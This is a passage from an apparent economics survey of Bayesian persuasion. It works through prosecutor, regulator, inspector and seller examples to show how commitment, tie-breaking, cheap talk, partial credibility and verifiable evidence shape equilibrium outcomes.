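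But the posteriors no longer average exactly to the prior. In the judge example, moving the posterior of 0.5 a hundredth of the way towards certain guilt gives 0.505, and the average rises from 0.3 to 0.303. A prosecutor whose prior was 0.303 could therefore get 0.6 from a hostile judge. The smaller the step, the closer this prior is to 0.3. Since ŵ is concave, it is continuous in the interior of the graph, so he must also be able to get 0.6, or as close to it as he likes, when the prior is 0.3.

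With two actions, the condition holds if δ, the receiver's net payoff from approval, is positive in at least one state and negative in at least one other, because each action is then uniquely best at some belief. So ties can't lower the sender's payoff when a good state and a bad state both have positive probability. The drug company from the previous section gets its 0.75 in every equilibrium, because it could recommend the harmful drug 49 percent of the time instead of half the time. The regulator would then strictly prefer to approve when the company recommends the drug, and the company would get approval with probability 0.745.

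Most games with finitely many states and actions satisfy the condition. It fails only if the receiver's largest possible gain from choosing some action over her best alternative is exactly zero, and almost any small change in her payoffs would make that gain positive or negative. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that the sender's payoff is unique for all but a negligible set of receiver payoffs. Payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution would fall in that set with probability zero.

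They have another result for games in which states and actions can be ranked, including games with a continuum of either. It requires that higher states make higher actions more attractive to the receiver. It also requires that, at every belief, either the receiver's payoff has a single peak as the action rises or the sender never prefers a middle action to both a lower and a higher one. With two actions there is no middle action, so the second requirement always holds, and the first means only that δ rises strictly with the state. The sender's payoff is then unique unless the lowest or highest state has positive probability and leaves the receiver indifferent.

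The advertising example meets these requirements, since δ is quality minus price and no single quality has positive probability. If consumers refuse to buy when indifferent, the firm can raise its cutoff from 0.4 to 0.41. The average quality above the cutoff is then 0.705, just over the price of 0.7, and consumers buy 59 percent of the time instead of 60.

A unique payoff for the sender doesn't always mean a unique outcome, or even a unique payoff for the receiver. Suppose that the drug company's profits from a harmful drug would exactly cover its legal costs, while it gains 1 from approval of an effective or useless one. In every equilibrium it gets 0.5, all from effective and useless drugs. But it doesn't care whether the regulator approves a harmful drug, and she will follow its recommendations as long as it recommends approving a harmful drug no more than half the time. Her gain can therefore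 be anything from 0 to 0.25. Such cases are also exceptional. Combining their theorem with one by Fei Li and Peter Norman, Lipnowski and colleagues conclude that in most finite games the receiver's behaviour in each state is also unique.

If the sender's choice leaves so few outcomes, an outsider might be able to detect it in the data. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2025) studies an analyst who never sees the sender but knows the receiver's preferences and how often she takes each action in each state. It gives necessary and sufficient conditions for those frequencies to come from a sender who chose the information to serve his own interests. In the judge's triangle, the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of the two conviction rates, so unless both weights are zero, it is highest at a corner or along an edge. The forensic test's outcome lies strictly inside the triangle, so a sender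 who cared about the verdict and could run any investigation would not have chosen it.

### When ties decide the outcome

Even with two actions, there are exceptions. Lipnowski and colleagues mention one in a footnote, with two equally likely states, θ = 0 and θ = 1, and two actions, a = 0 and a = 1. The sender's payoff is −a and the receiver's is aθ. For example, the sender could be a factory owner who wants to avoid an inspection, and the receiver an inspector. If the factory has a fault (θ = 1), the inspector gains 1 by inspecting it (a = 1). If it has no fault, she gets 0 whether or not she inspects.

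The inspector strictly prefers to inspect if she gives a fault any probability at all. If she is certain that there is none, she is indifferent. The owner's payoff under friendly tie-breaking, v, is therefore 0 at μ = 0 and −1 everywhere else, where μ is the probability of a fault. Its concavification is the straight line −μ, so v̂ is −1/2 at the prior. The owner gets this by proving that the factory is sound whenever it is, in which case a friendly inspector stays away. A hostile inspector comes anyway, so w is −1 at every belief and ŵ is −1 too. The equilibrium payoffs fill the whole interval

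[−1, −1/2].

If the inspector stays away from half of the factories she knows to be sound, for instance, the owner gets −3/4. Unlike the prosecutor, he can't fix this with better evidence, because even certainty that the factory is sound only makes her indifferent, so no belief makes staying away uniquely best. With two actions, this problem arises only when the receiver's net payoff never changes sign but is zero in some state.

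With three actions, ties can matter in another way. Lipnowski and colleagues give the judge a choice between acquittal, life imprisonment and the death penalty. She cares only about convicting the guilty and acquitting the innocent, so she is indifferent between the two sentences. The prosecutor gets 1 from a life sentence, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence, which he considers immoral. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25.

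If the judge breaks ties in his favour, this is the familiar problem, and his optimal investigation gets him 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If she breaks ties against him, the same investigation leads to a death sentence half the time and gives him −0.5, the worst payoff he could get from any investigation. He does better to reveal nothing and accept an acquittal, which gives him 0. His equilibrium payoffs are therefore the interval

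[0, 0.5].

Stronger evidence of guilt doesn't help the prosecutor either, because the judge is indifferent between the two sentences even when she is certain of guilt. She is indifferent at every belief, unlike the inspector, who is indifferent at only one, and both sentences are optimal for her whenever her belief in guilt is at least 0.5. The tie also affects how much she learns, because a prosecutor who expects a friendly judge runs his optimal investigation, while one who expects a hostile judge runs none.

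Bergemann and Morris write in their 2019 survey that with a single receiver the choice among equilibria reduces to breaking ties and "is not of substantive interest". The theorem supports this for a yes-or-no decision with a good state and a bad state, but the example of the judge with three possible verdicts shows that the choice can easily become interesting. Many decisions that we describe as yes or no include several ways of saying yes, such as approving a drug with or without a warning label. If the receiver is indifferent between them and the sender isn't, a model with two actions leaves out the choice that matters most to him.

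Lipnowski and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) gives a condition that is both, and some games in which the receiver has two equivalent actions satisfy it. Ties between these actions may not matter if, for example, the sender is also indifferent at the posterior where they arise. The paper also describes a tie-breaking rule for testing whether ties matter. The receiver discards any action that is optimal only on a negligible set of beliefs. Among equivalent actions, she keeps the one that is worst for the sender, and if she is still indifferent, she chooses the action he likes best. Under this rule, the inspector always inspects, so the owner gets −1, and the judge with three verdicts drops the life sentence, so the prosecutor gets 0. Both payoffs are the lower ends of their intervals. In the original two-verdict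 case, the rule discards nothing and the prosecutor still gets 0.6.

Exact indifference is probably rare outside a model, but the sender's payoff can be hard to predict even without it. Suppose the inspector loses 0.01 by inspecting a sound factory. She then strictly prefers to stay away when she is certain the factory is sound, and the owner gets about −0.495 in every equilibrium. If she instead gains 0.01 from inspecting a sound factory, she always inspects and he gets −1. His payoff is unique in both cases, but someone who didn't know which way her slight preference went could be wrong about it by half a unit.

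## Partial commitment and messages that cannot be checked

The prosecutor's 60 percent conviction rate depends on the judge believing that the report came from the investigation he announced. If he can change the report without her noticing, she has to consider whether he would have written the same thing whatever the investigation found.

### Cheap talk with two actions

Suppose first that the prosecutor is free to say anything, true or false. If two of his messages led to different chances of conviction, he would always send the one with the higher chance, whether or not the defendant was guilty. So all the messages he sends must lead to the same chance of conviction. The judge's posteriors average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one of these messages leaves her probability of guilt at 0.3 or below, where she acquits. She must then acquit after all of them. Kamenica and Lin (2024) point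 out in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that this certain acquittal is the only equilibrium outcome.

The prosecutor could still send one message that leaves her belief at 0.1 and another that leaves it at 0.4, since both lead to an acquittal and he is indifferent between them. But nothing he says can change the verdict. The argument works for any number of states, so the drug company from the earlier example would never get approval by talk alone.

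Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, describe this using the graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. A sender with commitment can join any two points on the graph with a straight line. Without commitment, a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can use only horizontal lines, because all his messages must be worth the same to him. The highest payoff he can reach this way is given by the quasiconcave envelope, the smallest function above his payoff that never rises again after falling. The prosecutor's payoff steps up once, from 0 to 1, so no horizontal line above zero connects points on both sides of the prior.

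With a third action, such a line may exist. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk*, by Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky, adapts an example from Lipnowski and Ravid in which an expert advises a policymaker who can adopt policy A, adopt policy B or do nothing. There are two equally likely states, and she adopts A if she gives the first a probability of at least 0.6, B if she gives the second at least 0.6, and otherwise does nothing. The expert gets 3 from A, 4 from B and 1 from nothing, whatever the state. He recommends B whenever the second state holds and two-thirds of the time when the first does, and otherwise recommends A. After hearing "B", she gives the second state a probability of exactly 0.6, so she is indifferent between B and doing nothing, and she adopts B two-thirds of the time. This lowers his expected payoff from "B" to 3, the same as from "A", so he has no reason to depart from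 the plan and she can believe him. He gets 3 instead of the 1 he would get if she did nothing, though with commitment he could get about 3.8.

Such equilibria can be fragile. Arieli and colleagues show that, with two states, when the receiver has a little private information, the sender's best informative equilibrium survives only if one of his messages makes the receiver certain of the state, as "A" does here. Barton (2024), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, adds small random variations to the sender's preferences that only the sender knows. Persuasion then generally fails if his preferences are statistically independent of the receiver's.

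### When talk can inform

For talk to affect a yes-or-no decision, the sender must want approval in some states and rejection in others. Let s(θ) again be his net payoff from approval. If two messages lead to different chances of approval, he sends the more favourable one wherever s is positive and the less favourable one wherever s is negative. Apart from exact ties, talk can therefore matter in only one way: he says "approve" precisely when he wants approval, and the receiver does as he says. She is willing to if

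Σ μ₀(θ) · δ(θ) ≥ 0 over the states where s(θ) > 0, and

Σ μ₀(θ) · δ(θ) ≤ 0 over the states where s(θ) < 0.

The receiver needs to agree with the sender only on average within each group of states, not in every state. Cheap talk with two actions therefore has at most two outcomes, apart from ties. Either the receiver ignores the sender, which is always an equilibrium, or the sender gets his preferred action in every state.

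The drug company that fears lawsuits over harmful drugs prefers a plan that approves every drug except the harmful ones. This plan also benefits the regulator, so the company does as well with talk alone as it would with commitment. If harmful drugs were instead profitable and useless ones lost money, the company would recommend effective and harmful drugs. Together these are worth 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 to the regulator, so she would ignore its recommendations. With commitment, the company could recommend the harmful drug four times out of five and she would still follow its recommendations.

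That fraction of four out of five illustrates Kamenica and Lin's main theorem, which states that for almost all preferences in finite games, commitment is valuable to the sender exactly when his best information structure requires randomisation. Suppose his best structure always sends the same signal in the same state. The receiver then typically has a strict preference for following each recommendation, and would still follow it if the sender changed a few recommendations. If the sender wanted to change any, he could therefore change a few and gain, so the structure wouldn't have been the best. He has no wish to change any, so he doesn't need commitment.

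Commitment can still be valuable when randomising is banned. A prosecutor who could commit only to tests without randomness would reveal the truth and get a conviction 30 percent of the time rather than never. Kamenica and Lin also apply the theorem to schools. If a school gains from committing to a grading policy, it must want to give different grades to some students who are alike in everything that matters to the school or to employers.

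They also calculate how often commitment has no value when both parties' payoffs are random. With two actions, the share is at least 1/4 and approaches 1/4 as the number of states grows. This follows from the two conditions above. By symmetry, the receiver agrees with the sender about each group of states with probability 1/2, and so about both with probability 1/4. This fraction has little bearing on prosecutors and salesmen, though, because random payoffs over many states almost never produce a sender who wants approval in all of them.

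*Information Design in Cheap Talk* (Lyu and Suen, 2022) studies a sender who publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private and can then say anything. If his payoff doesn't depend on the state, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in ordinary cheap talk. The prosecutor therefore still gets nothing if he commits to an investigation but not to reporting its result.

If the sender's preferences vary with the state, committing to a test can help by limiting what the sender knows. Suppose approving a useless drug gives the regulator a payoff of −1.5 instead of −0.5, and the company gains 1 from approval of an effective or useless drug and loses 1 from approval of a harmful one. If the company knows the state, it will recommend useless drugs as well as effective ones. The regulator will ignore its recommendations because her expected payoff from following them, 0.40 − 0.45, is negative.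 If the company's test shows only whether the drug is effective, the company expects to lose from approval of a drug that isn't, because such a drug is more likely to be harmful than useless. The company then reports honestly, and the regulator approves every effective drug.

### A report that the sender may have rewritten

Most real institutions bind the sender to a report only partly. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) models this with a single number, the sender's credibility χ. The sender publicly announces an official report, which is an information structure. With probability χ, the receiver gets the message that this report produces. Otherwise, the sender learns the state and chooses the message himself. The receiver sees the message but not whether it came from the report or the sender. The model reduces to Bayesian persuasion when χ = 1 and to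 cheap talk when χ = 0.

Suppose there are 100 defendants and credibility is 0.6. The 60 genuine reports cover 18 guilty defendants and 42 innocent ones, and the 40 rewritten reports cover 12 guilty and 28 innocent. If any message leads to a conviction, the prosecutor sends it in all 40 cases he rewrites. If he announces a fully honest official report, the judge sees "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 28 innocent ones, so she convicts all 58. He can also design the official report to label two more innocent defendants "guilty", which brings the total to 60 convictions, the same as with full commitment.

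Rewriting incriminates a share 1 − χ of innocent defendants, and the judge will tolerate a share of at most 3/7. As long as χ is at least 4/7, the prosecutor can still get convictions 60 percent of the time by announcing a more honest official report than he would with full commitment. That report incriminates an innocent defendant with probability 3/7 when χ is 1, about 0.29 when χ is 0.8, and zero when χ is 4/7. When χ is below 4/7, even a fully honest official report leaves too many innocent defendants reported as guilty. At a χ of 0.5, for example, the judge receives "guilty" reports on 30 guilty and 35 innocent defendants. She acquits them all, and the conviction rate drops from 60 percent to zero.

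The same reasoning gives the critical credibility for any prior μ and any threshold t above it. With an honest official report, the receiver's posterior after the favourable message is

μ / (μ + (1 − χ)(1 − μ)).

Requiring this to be at least t and solving for χ gives

χ ≥ 1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ)).

The fraction on the right is the share of bad cases that win approval under the best structure with full commitment. The critical credibility is therefore the share of bad cases which that structure correctly turns down. With the prosecutor's prior of 0.3, it rises quickly with the judge's strictness:

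| Judge's threshold | Critical credibility | Convictions at or above it | Convictions below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 75% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 43% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 33% | 0 |

A prosecutor facing the strictest of these judges gains little from persuasion, and he loses that gain if he rewrites more than about one report in twenty. Lipnowski and colleagues also let credibility vary with the state. In that case, only the prosecutor's credibility when the defendant is innocent matters to him, because guilty defendants get the incriminating message whether or not he rewrites the report.

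With more than two states, the sender's payoff may decline as credibility falls, before dropping to zero. Rewritten reports win approval in every state, so we can add the condition α(θ) ≥ 1 − χ to the full-commitment linear programme. The drug company's best plan gets harmful drugs approved half the time, so it remains feasible until credibility falls to 0.5. Below that, rewriting gets more harmful drugs approved than the plan allows, and the company has to accept fewer approvals of useless ones. At a credibility of 0.4, its approval rate is 0.70 instead of 0.75. The rate falls to 0.69 at a credibility of about 0.385, where rewritten reports alone use up the regulator's whole surplus, and then drops to zero.

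A company that prefers some rejections needs less credibility, because it doesn't rewrite every report to favour approval. The company that profits from harmful drugs but not from useless ones wants harmful drugs approved 80 percent of the time, so it can do as well as it would with full commitment even if it rewrites 80 percent of reports.

Sudden drops of this kind are common. Lipnowski and colleagues study a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. They show that a small loss of credibility causes such a drop at some prior and some level of credibility, unless the receiver would give him his best result in every state if she knew the state. With two actions, he avoids these drops at every prior only if she would approve in every state, and then he doesn't need to persuade her.

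They also find that a drop rarely happens right at full credibility. It happens there only if the receiver must rule out some state entirely before she takes the sender's favourite action. This is the case for the factory owner from the previous section, because the inspector stays away only if she is certain that there is no fault. Her threshold in the formula is 1, and so is the critical credibility, which means she always inspects if the owner can rewrite even one report in a thousand.

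### When the receiver gains from a weaker sender

In all these two-action examples, the sender's loss of credibility doesn't change the receiver's payoff in his preferred equilibrium. She gets her default payoff either way, because above the critical value he extracts all her surplus, and below it she learns nothing useful.

With three actions she can gain. In Lipnowski and colleagues' main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment, worth 2 to the leader, if it thinks the probability of a good economy is at least 3/4. It invests nothing if that probability is below 1/4, and otherwise makes a small investment, worth 1. If the bank is fully credible, the best report for the leader moves the firm's belief to 3/4 or 1/4 with equal probability,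 so the firm makes a large investment half the time and a small one otherwise. The leader gets 1.5 on average, and the firm's expected profit is 1/4, the same as without any report.

If credibility falls to 2/3, that report no longer works, because the firm would discount the good news. The leader does best by commissioning a fully honest report. The firm then hears good news two-thirds of the time and is just willing to make the large investment. When it hears bad news, it knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. The leader's average falls to 4/3, but the firm's profit rises to 1/3. Below 2/3, the firm won't make the large investment even if the leader commissions an honest report, and the leader's average falls to 1.

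The leader had been hiding bad news that was useful to the firm, and lower credibility forced her to reveal it so that her good news would still be believed. The prosecutor has no such news to reveal, because an acquittal under his best investigation already proves innocence. A more honest official report therefore only offsets his rewriting.

### The payoff set under partial credibility

These results assume that the sender gets his preferred equilibrium, which is less plausible when he can't fully control his own report. In 2024, Lipnowski and colleagues dropped this assumption for senders whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. They found that partial credibility can only shift the set of equilibrium payoffs downwards compared with full commitment.

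For the prosecutor, that set was the single point 0.6. With a credibility of 0.6, zero is also an equilibrium payoff. If the judge plans to ignore every report, the prosecutor doesn't care what he writes in the 40 cases he controls, so he might incriminate the 28 innocent defendants and clear the 12 guilty ones. Even if the official report is honest in the other 60 cases, "guilty" then covers 18 guilty and 28 innocent defendants, and "innocent" covers 12 guilty and 42 innocent, so the judge is right to acquit everyone.

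At a credibility of 0.8 this no longer works. The genuine reports cover 24 guilty defendants, and the prosecutor can rewrite only 14 reports about innocent ones, so the judge must take an honest official report seriously. He can add almost 10 more innocent defendants to the official report before she could again ignore it, which guarantees him a conviction rate of almost 54 percent. The same calculation for other values gives these limits:

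| Credibility | Lowest equilibrium payoff | Highest equilibrium payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 4/7, up to 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

When χ is above 0.7, the lowest payoff is 0.3 + 0.3χ, which rises to 0.6 at χ = 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove more generally that, for almost all receiver preferences in finite games, the sender's payoff in every equilibrium approaches the full-commitment value as χ approaches 1. This result strongly supports using the commitment model for nearly incorruptible institutions, but it doesn't establish how close to incorruptible they must be.

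The zero payoffs between 4/7 and 0.7 deserve less weight than the collapse below 4/7, which happens because the prosecutor behaves as we would expect. Between 4/7 and 0.7, he gets zero only if he expects the judge to ignore him and then rewrites his reports against his own interests. If he rewrote them at random, the judge would again have reason to trust an honest official report.

### Seeing only the totals

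An employer may know how many students get each grade without knowing how the school grades each student. In *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022), the receiver sees the overall distribution of messages, and the sender can depart from his announced policy only in ways that leave this distribution unchanged. The school can swap one student's A for another's C, but it can't give everyone an A.

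With two actions, their condition for a credible policy reduces to a comparison of pairs. Whenever the receiver approves in state θ and rejects in state θ′, the sender must not gain from swapping the two:

s(θ) ≥ s(θ′).

The outcome must also be obedient. The prosecutor values every conviction equally, so no swap helps him and every obedient outcome is credible. He gets his 60 percent in the best of these outcomes, but he would get nothing if the judge saw only the one report in front of her.

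A used-car seller facing the same prior and threshold as the prosecutor does much worse. A sale is worth 2 to him, an unsold good car is worth 1, and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. With full commitment, he would copy the prosecutor's plan and pass 60 percent of his cars, including all the good ones. But if the buyer sees only the percentage that pass, the seller can fail every good car and pass bad ones instead, selling just as many cars while keeping the good ones. He has a reason to make such swaps under any policy that sells some cars and not others, so in equilibrium he sells nothing.

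Both parties gain from the sale of a good car, but the seller would gain more by selling a bad one, and the buyer would gain less. Lyu and Suen find that such opposed incentives also block all communication in their model. Unlike the seller, a school that gets 2 from placing a good student and 1 from placing a weak one gains more when quality is higher. Swapping a good student for a weak one would lower its payoff, so its best policy under full commitment remains credible. Lin and Liu prove that this holds for two actions whenever both parties' net payoffs from approval rise with the state.

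The prosecutor's success is therefore fragile, because he is exactly indifferent to every swap and a slight change in his preferences could give him the incentives of either the school or the car seller. Even if an unsold good car were worth only 0.01 to the seller, he would still sell nothing. Lin and Liu conclude that a sender whose payoff doesn't depend on the state can do without full commitment if he publishes his message distribution, but relying on this seems safe only if we are confident that he doesn't have even a small reason to favour the bad cases.

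The receiver also needs many cases to compare. *Credible Persuasion* assumes a large population and shows that large finite samples give similar results. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* derives the same restriction from repeated conversations in which the receiver never learns whether earlier messages were true. If the states are independent draws from the same distribution, the lies that go undetected are exactly those that preserve the frequency of each message. A regulator can't use this check on a company seeking approval for its only drug, because there are no other cases to compare.

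### Costly lies and hidden tests

Fines or damage to the sender's reputation can also discourage lying. Nguyen and Tan (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, study senders for whom the cost of a message depends on what their test found. In a simple version, a false report lowers the prosecutor's payoff by c, where a conviction is worth 1. If c is at least 1, he never lies and gets his full 0.6. If c is smaller, the judge can convict at most a fraction c of the time after an incriminating report, because otherwise the prosecutor would always lie. She is willing to do this because his best investigation leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting after such a report, and his payoff is 0.6c. His payoff therefore falls gradually as the cost of lying falls, whereas it collapses suddenly when credibility falls.

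Finally, a sender may report his announced test truthfully but run others in secret and show only the results he likes. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) study this case in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*. No equilibrium gives the sender his full-commitment payoff if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain from selective disclosure after his best public experiment. The second condition fails when there are two actions and the sender always wants approval. A conviction already gives the prosecutor what he wants, and an acquittal under his best investigation proves innocence, which no further evidence can undo. He can therefore still get the full 60 percent conviction rate when secret tests are possible, although he could not if he rewrote half of his reports.

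## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

A prosecutor who can hide evidence but cannot lie gets convictions 30 percent of the time if defendants differ only in whether they are guilty. This is half the 60 percent he could get with commitment. If he can prove more detailed facts about each case, he may be able to get the full 60 percent. This section assumes that he always wants approval, which here means a conviction, and that he can make any true statement, however vague. At first, it also assumes that he knows the state.

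### Unravelling

Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3 or 4, all equally likely, and he can prove which it is. The buyer orders a number of units equal to the quality she expects. If sellers never revealed anything, she would order 2.5 units, so a seller with quality 4 would do better to prove it and sell 4. Silence would then mean a quality of 1, 2 or 3, which average 2, so a seller with quality 3 would prove it too. That would leave 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so a seller with quality 2 would also prove it. Only a seller with quality 1 has no reason to prove it, and the buyer can infer his quality from his silence.

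Economists call this chain of disclosures unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. According to the argument, all the information comes out in every equilibrium, even if no law requires disclosure.

The argument works only if the seller knows the quality, the buyer knows that he knows it, and he can prove it at no cost. If the buyer thought the seller might have no evidence, a seller with bad evidence could stay silent and be mistaken for one with none. Economists have studied this possibility since a 1985 article by Ronald Dye. The argument also requires that the seller always want a larger order and that the buyer order more whenever her opinion of the product improves, however slightly.

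A yes-or-no decision violates this last assumption. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) emphasises that the same is true for any receiver with a limited number of actions. Suppose the buyer wants at most one unit and buys it if she expects a quality of at least 3. The seller can tell her that the quality is at least 2 whenever that is true. Qualities 2, 3 and 4 average 3, so she buys. A seller with quality 4 already makes the sale and gains nothing by proving more, so the unravelling never starts. A seller with quality 1 can't make the statement. The seller therefore makes a sale three-quarters of the time in this equilibrium, compared with half the time under full disclosure, which is also an equilibrium.

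### Which states can win approval

Titova determined in 2022 exactly which outcomes are possible. Her states form a continuum in which no single state has positive probability, and her receiver rejects without information and approves when indifferent. Let A be the set of states in which the receiver would approve if she knew the state. Then W is the approved set of some equilibrium if and only if

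A ⊆ W and E[δ(θ) | θ in W] ≥ 0.

The receiver must approve in every state where she would approve if fully informed. She may also approve in some bad states, as long as approval is worth it to her on average across all the states where she approves.

The proof that every equilibrium meets these conditions starts from the sender's freedom to choose among true messages. If he sometimes wins approval in a state, some message available there leads to approval, and he will always send such a message. So in each state the receiver either always approves or always rejects. In any state θ in A, the sender can win approval by sending the message {θ}, which proves the state, so W must contain all of A.

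The receiver's average net payoff from approval over W cannot be negative, because she approves after a message only if she expects approval to be worth at least zero to her. In every state in W, the sender sends only messages that win approval, and in every other state no such message is available to him. Her expected net payoff over W is therefore the sum of her expected net payoffs after these messages, weighted by how often he sends each one, and none of those terms is negative.

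Conversely, suppose a set W meets both conditions. Let the sender say "the state is in W" when it is and "the state is not in W" when it isn't. The receiver approves after the first statement because W meets the condition on the average. She rejects after the second because W contains all the good states, so only bad ones remain.

If any other message leaves open a bad state, Titova has the receiver conclude that the true state is bad and reject. The sender then has no reason to change his messages. In W he already has approval. Outside W the true state is bad, and he can't claim that it is in W. Any other message he could send must include the true state, so the receiver would reject.

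### Degrees of guilt

Titova applies the theorem to a version of the prosecutor's case in which guilt varies from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The judge wants to convict defendants whose guilt is at least 0.7. She gains 1 from convicting one of them and loses 1 from convicting anyone else. As in the original case, 30 percent of defendants meet her standard for guilt, and she needs a probability of at least 0.5 that a defendant meets it to convict.

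The approved set must contain everyone above 0.7, who make up 30 percent of defendants. It may also contain others, as long as they make up no more than another 30 percent. If the prosecutor uses a single cutoff, these are some of the possible equilibria:

| Statement that leads to conviction | Share of defendants convicted | Judge's gain over always acquitting |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 0.7" | 30% | 0.3 |
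| "At least 0.6" | 40% | 0.2 |
| "At least 0.5" | 50% | 0.1 |
| "At least 0.4" | 60% | 0 |

The first row has the same outcome as unravelling and is the prosecutor's worst equilibrium. The last row is his best, and it matches what he could get with commitment. The conviction rate and the judge's gain add up to 0.6 in every row, because each extra conviction is wrongful and reduces her gain by as much as it raises his payoff.

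The approved set doesn't have to be a single range. The prosecutor could also get convictions 60 percent of the time by saying "below 0.3 or above 0.7", because this judge considers all wrongful convictions equally bad. If the judge's loss instead grew with the defendant's innocence, so that she convicted only when average guilt was at least 0.7, she would acquit, because guilt in this set averages 0.5. "At least 0.4" would still work, since guilt between 0.4 and 1 averages 0.7. The firm from the earlier advertising example can use the same cutoff without committing to a campaign, if it can prove that its product's quality is above 0.4.

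These equilibria depend on the judge's scepticism. Suppose she convicts when the prosecutor says that guilt is "at least 0.4", and the defendant's guilt is 0.37. The prosecutor could truthfully say that it is "between 0.35 and 0.4, or above 0.7". If the judge took this at face value, she would convict, because six-sevenths of the defendants who fit that description are above 0.7. But a prosecutor whose defendant is above 0.7 can already get a conviction by saying "at least 0.4". Only a prosecutor whose defendant is below 0.4 needs the other statement, so the judge can reasonably suspect that guilt is below 0.4 when she hears it.

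Titova's judge would also acquit after "at least 0.5", which seems strange because that statement is stronger than the one she accepts. But the equilibrium doesn't depend on this. Only prosecutors who can already get a conviction could say "at least 0.5", so no prosecutor would have a reason to deviate if she convicted after it.

The same kind of suspicion supports the unravelling equilibrium. If prosecutors normally prove guilt above 0.7 whenever they can, a judge who hears "at least 0.4" has good reason to think the true figure is below 0.7. Ruling out unreasonable beliefs is therefore not enough to predict which equilibrium will occur. Shishkin and colleagues report that, in a closely related model, all equilibria in which the sender simply recommends an action pass two standard tests for unreasonable beliefs. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (Gieczewski and Titova, 2026) proposes another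 test. In a class of games where each type of sender can either reveal himself or imitate certain others, this test generally selects the outcome that the receiver would choose if she could commit to her responses.

The prosecutor gets 60 percent in every equilibrium with commitment, but with evidence alone he may get anything from 30 to 60 percent, depending on which statements the judge accepts. He would therefore have good reason to prefer commitment if he could choose.

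Titova's result extends to several receivers if the sender speaks to each in private and each cares only about the state and her own decision. For example, a prosecutor who needs the votes of half a jury can choose a separate approved set for each juror. Each set must meet the two conditions for that juror, and the prosecutor's best equilibrium again gives him his commitment payoff.

### Why two states are not enough

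In the original two-state case, the commitment plan incriminates each innocent defendant with probability 3/7. A prosecutor who knows that a defendant is innocent would not accept the remaining 4/7 chance of acquittal. If any message he could send about innocent defendants led to a conviction, he would send it about all of them. The judge would then face 30 guilty defendants and 70 innocent ones, and she would acquit.

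When guilt varies continuously, differences in the facts can replace the randomisation. Exactly 3/7 of the defendants below 0.7 are above 0.4, and the prosecutor can truthfully say "at least 0.4" about those defendants but not about the other 4/7.

The same approach works for any continuum of states, because under the best commitment plan the receiver always approves in good states, and her approval is random only in bad states that are all equally harmful. We can split those bad states into a group in which she always approves and a group in which she never does, keeping the total probability of approval the same. The resulting set of approved states meets both of Titova's conditions.

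With finitely many states, such a split may be impossible. With commitment, the drug company from earlier gets approval 75 percent of the time by recommending the harmful drug half the time. If the company knows the state and can't commit, the regulator must either always or never approve the harmful drug. Her loss from always approving it would exceed her surplus, so in the company's best equilibrium, she approves only effective and useless drugs, and the approval rate is 50 percent.

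Now suppose that half of the harmful drugs damage the heart and half damage the liver, and that the company can prove when a drug does not damage the heart. The regulator then approves every drug with this proof. That means all effective and useless drugs and the harmful ones that damage the liver, for an approval rate of 75 percent. The company needed only one more provable fact to reach this rate, not a continuum of states, even though the regulator considers the two kinds of harm equally bad.

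Titova and Zhang show that this holds approximately when every state is unlikely enough. If the receiver's net payoff is different in every state, the commitment plan randomises in at most one state. The sender can give up approval in that state and follow the plan in all the others, so he loses less than that state's prior probability.

They also add random labels to a model with finitely many states. A label doesn't affect anyone's payoffs, but the sender can make true statements about it. Suppose every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones happened to be near the scene of the crime, and the prosecutor can prove this when it is true. If he does so whenever he can, the judge convicts 30 guilty defendants and 30 innocent ones, just as she would under the commitment plan.

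If the labels are detailed enough, an outcome is an equilibrium whenever it meets the obedience conditions and gives the sender at least what he would get by revealing the state. In the triangle of conviction rates from earlier, these outcomes form the vertical edge from (1, 0), where the judge learns the truth, to (1, 3/7), the prosecutor's best outcome. Only (1, 0) is an equilibrium without labels, and only (1, 3/7) is an equilibrium with commitment.

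With two actions, the sender can also reach this whole edge if he knows the state and publicly commissions a random test whose result he can't hide. In both cases, chance determines what he can prove.

### More than two actions

Titova and Zhang extend the theory to any finite number of actions, which the sender ranks in the same order in every state. Every equilibrium outcome must be obedient and must give the sender, in each state, at least what he would get by proving that state. For outcomes that assign a single action to each state, these two conditions are also sufficient.

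The sender can therefore get his commitment payoff in equilibrium exactly when some optimal commitment plan involves no randomisation and never gives him a reason to prove the state. If the states form a continuum and none has positive probability, an optimal plan without randomisation always exists. With two actions, some such plan also never gives him a reason to prove the state, because he can recommend approval in every good state. With three or more actions, he may want to prove some states in which the plan recommends a middle action.

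Shishkin and colleagues illustrate this with a seller who offers a product on its own or in a bundle with an add-on. Quality is uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer chooses the bundle if she expects a quality of at least 3/4, the product alone if she expects between 1/2 and 3/4, and nothing if she expects less. The bundle earns the seller 1 and the product alone earns him p.

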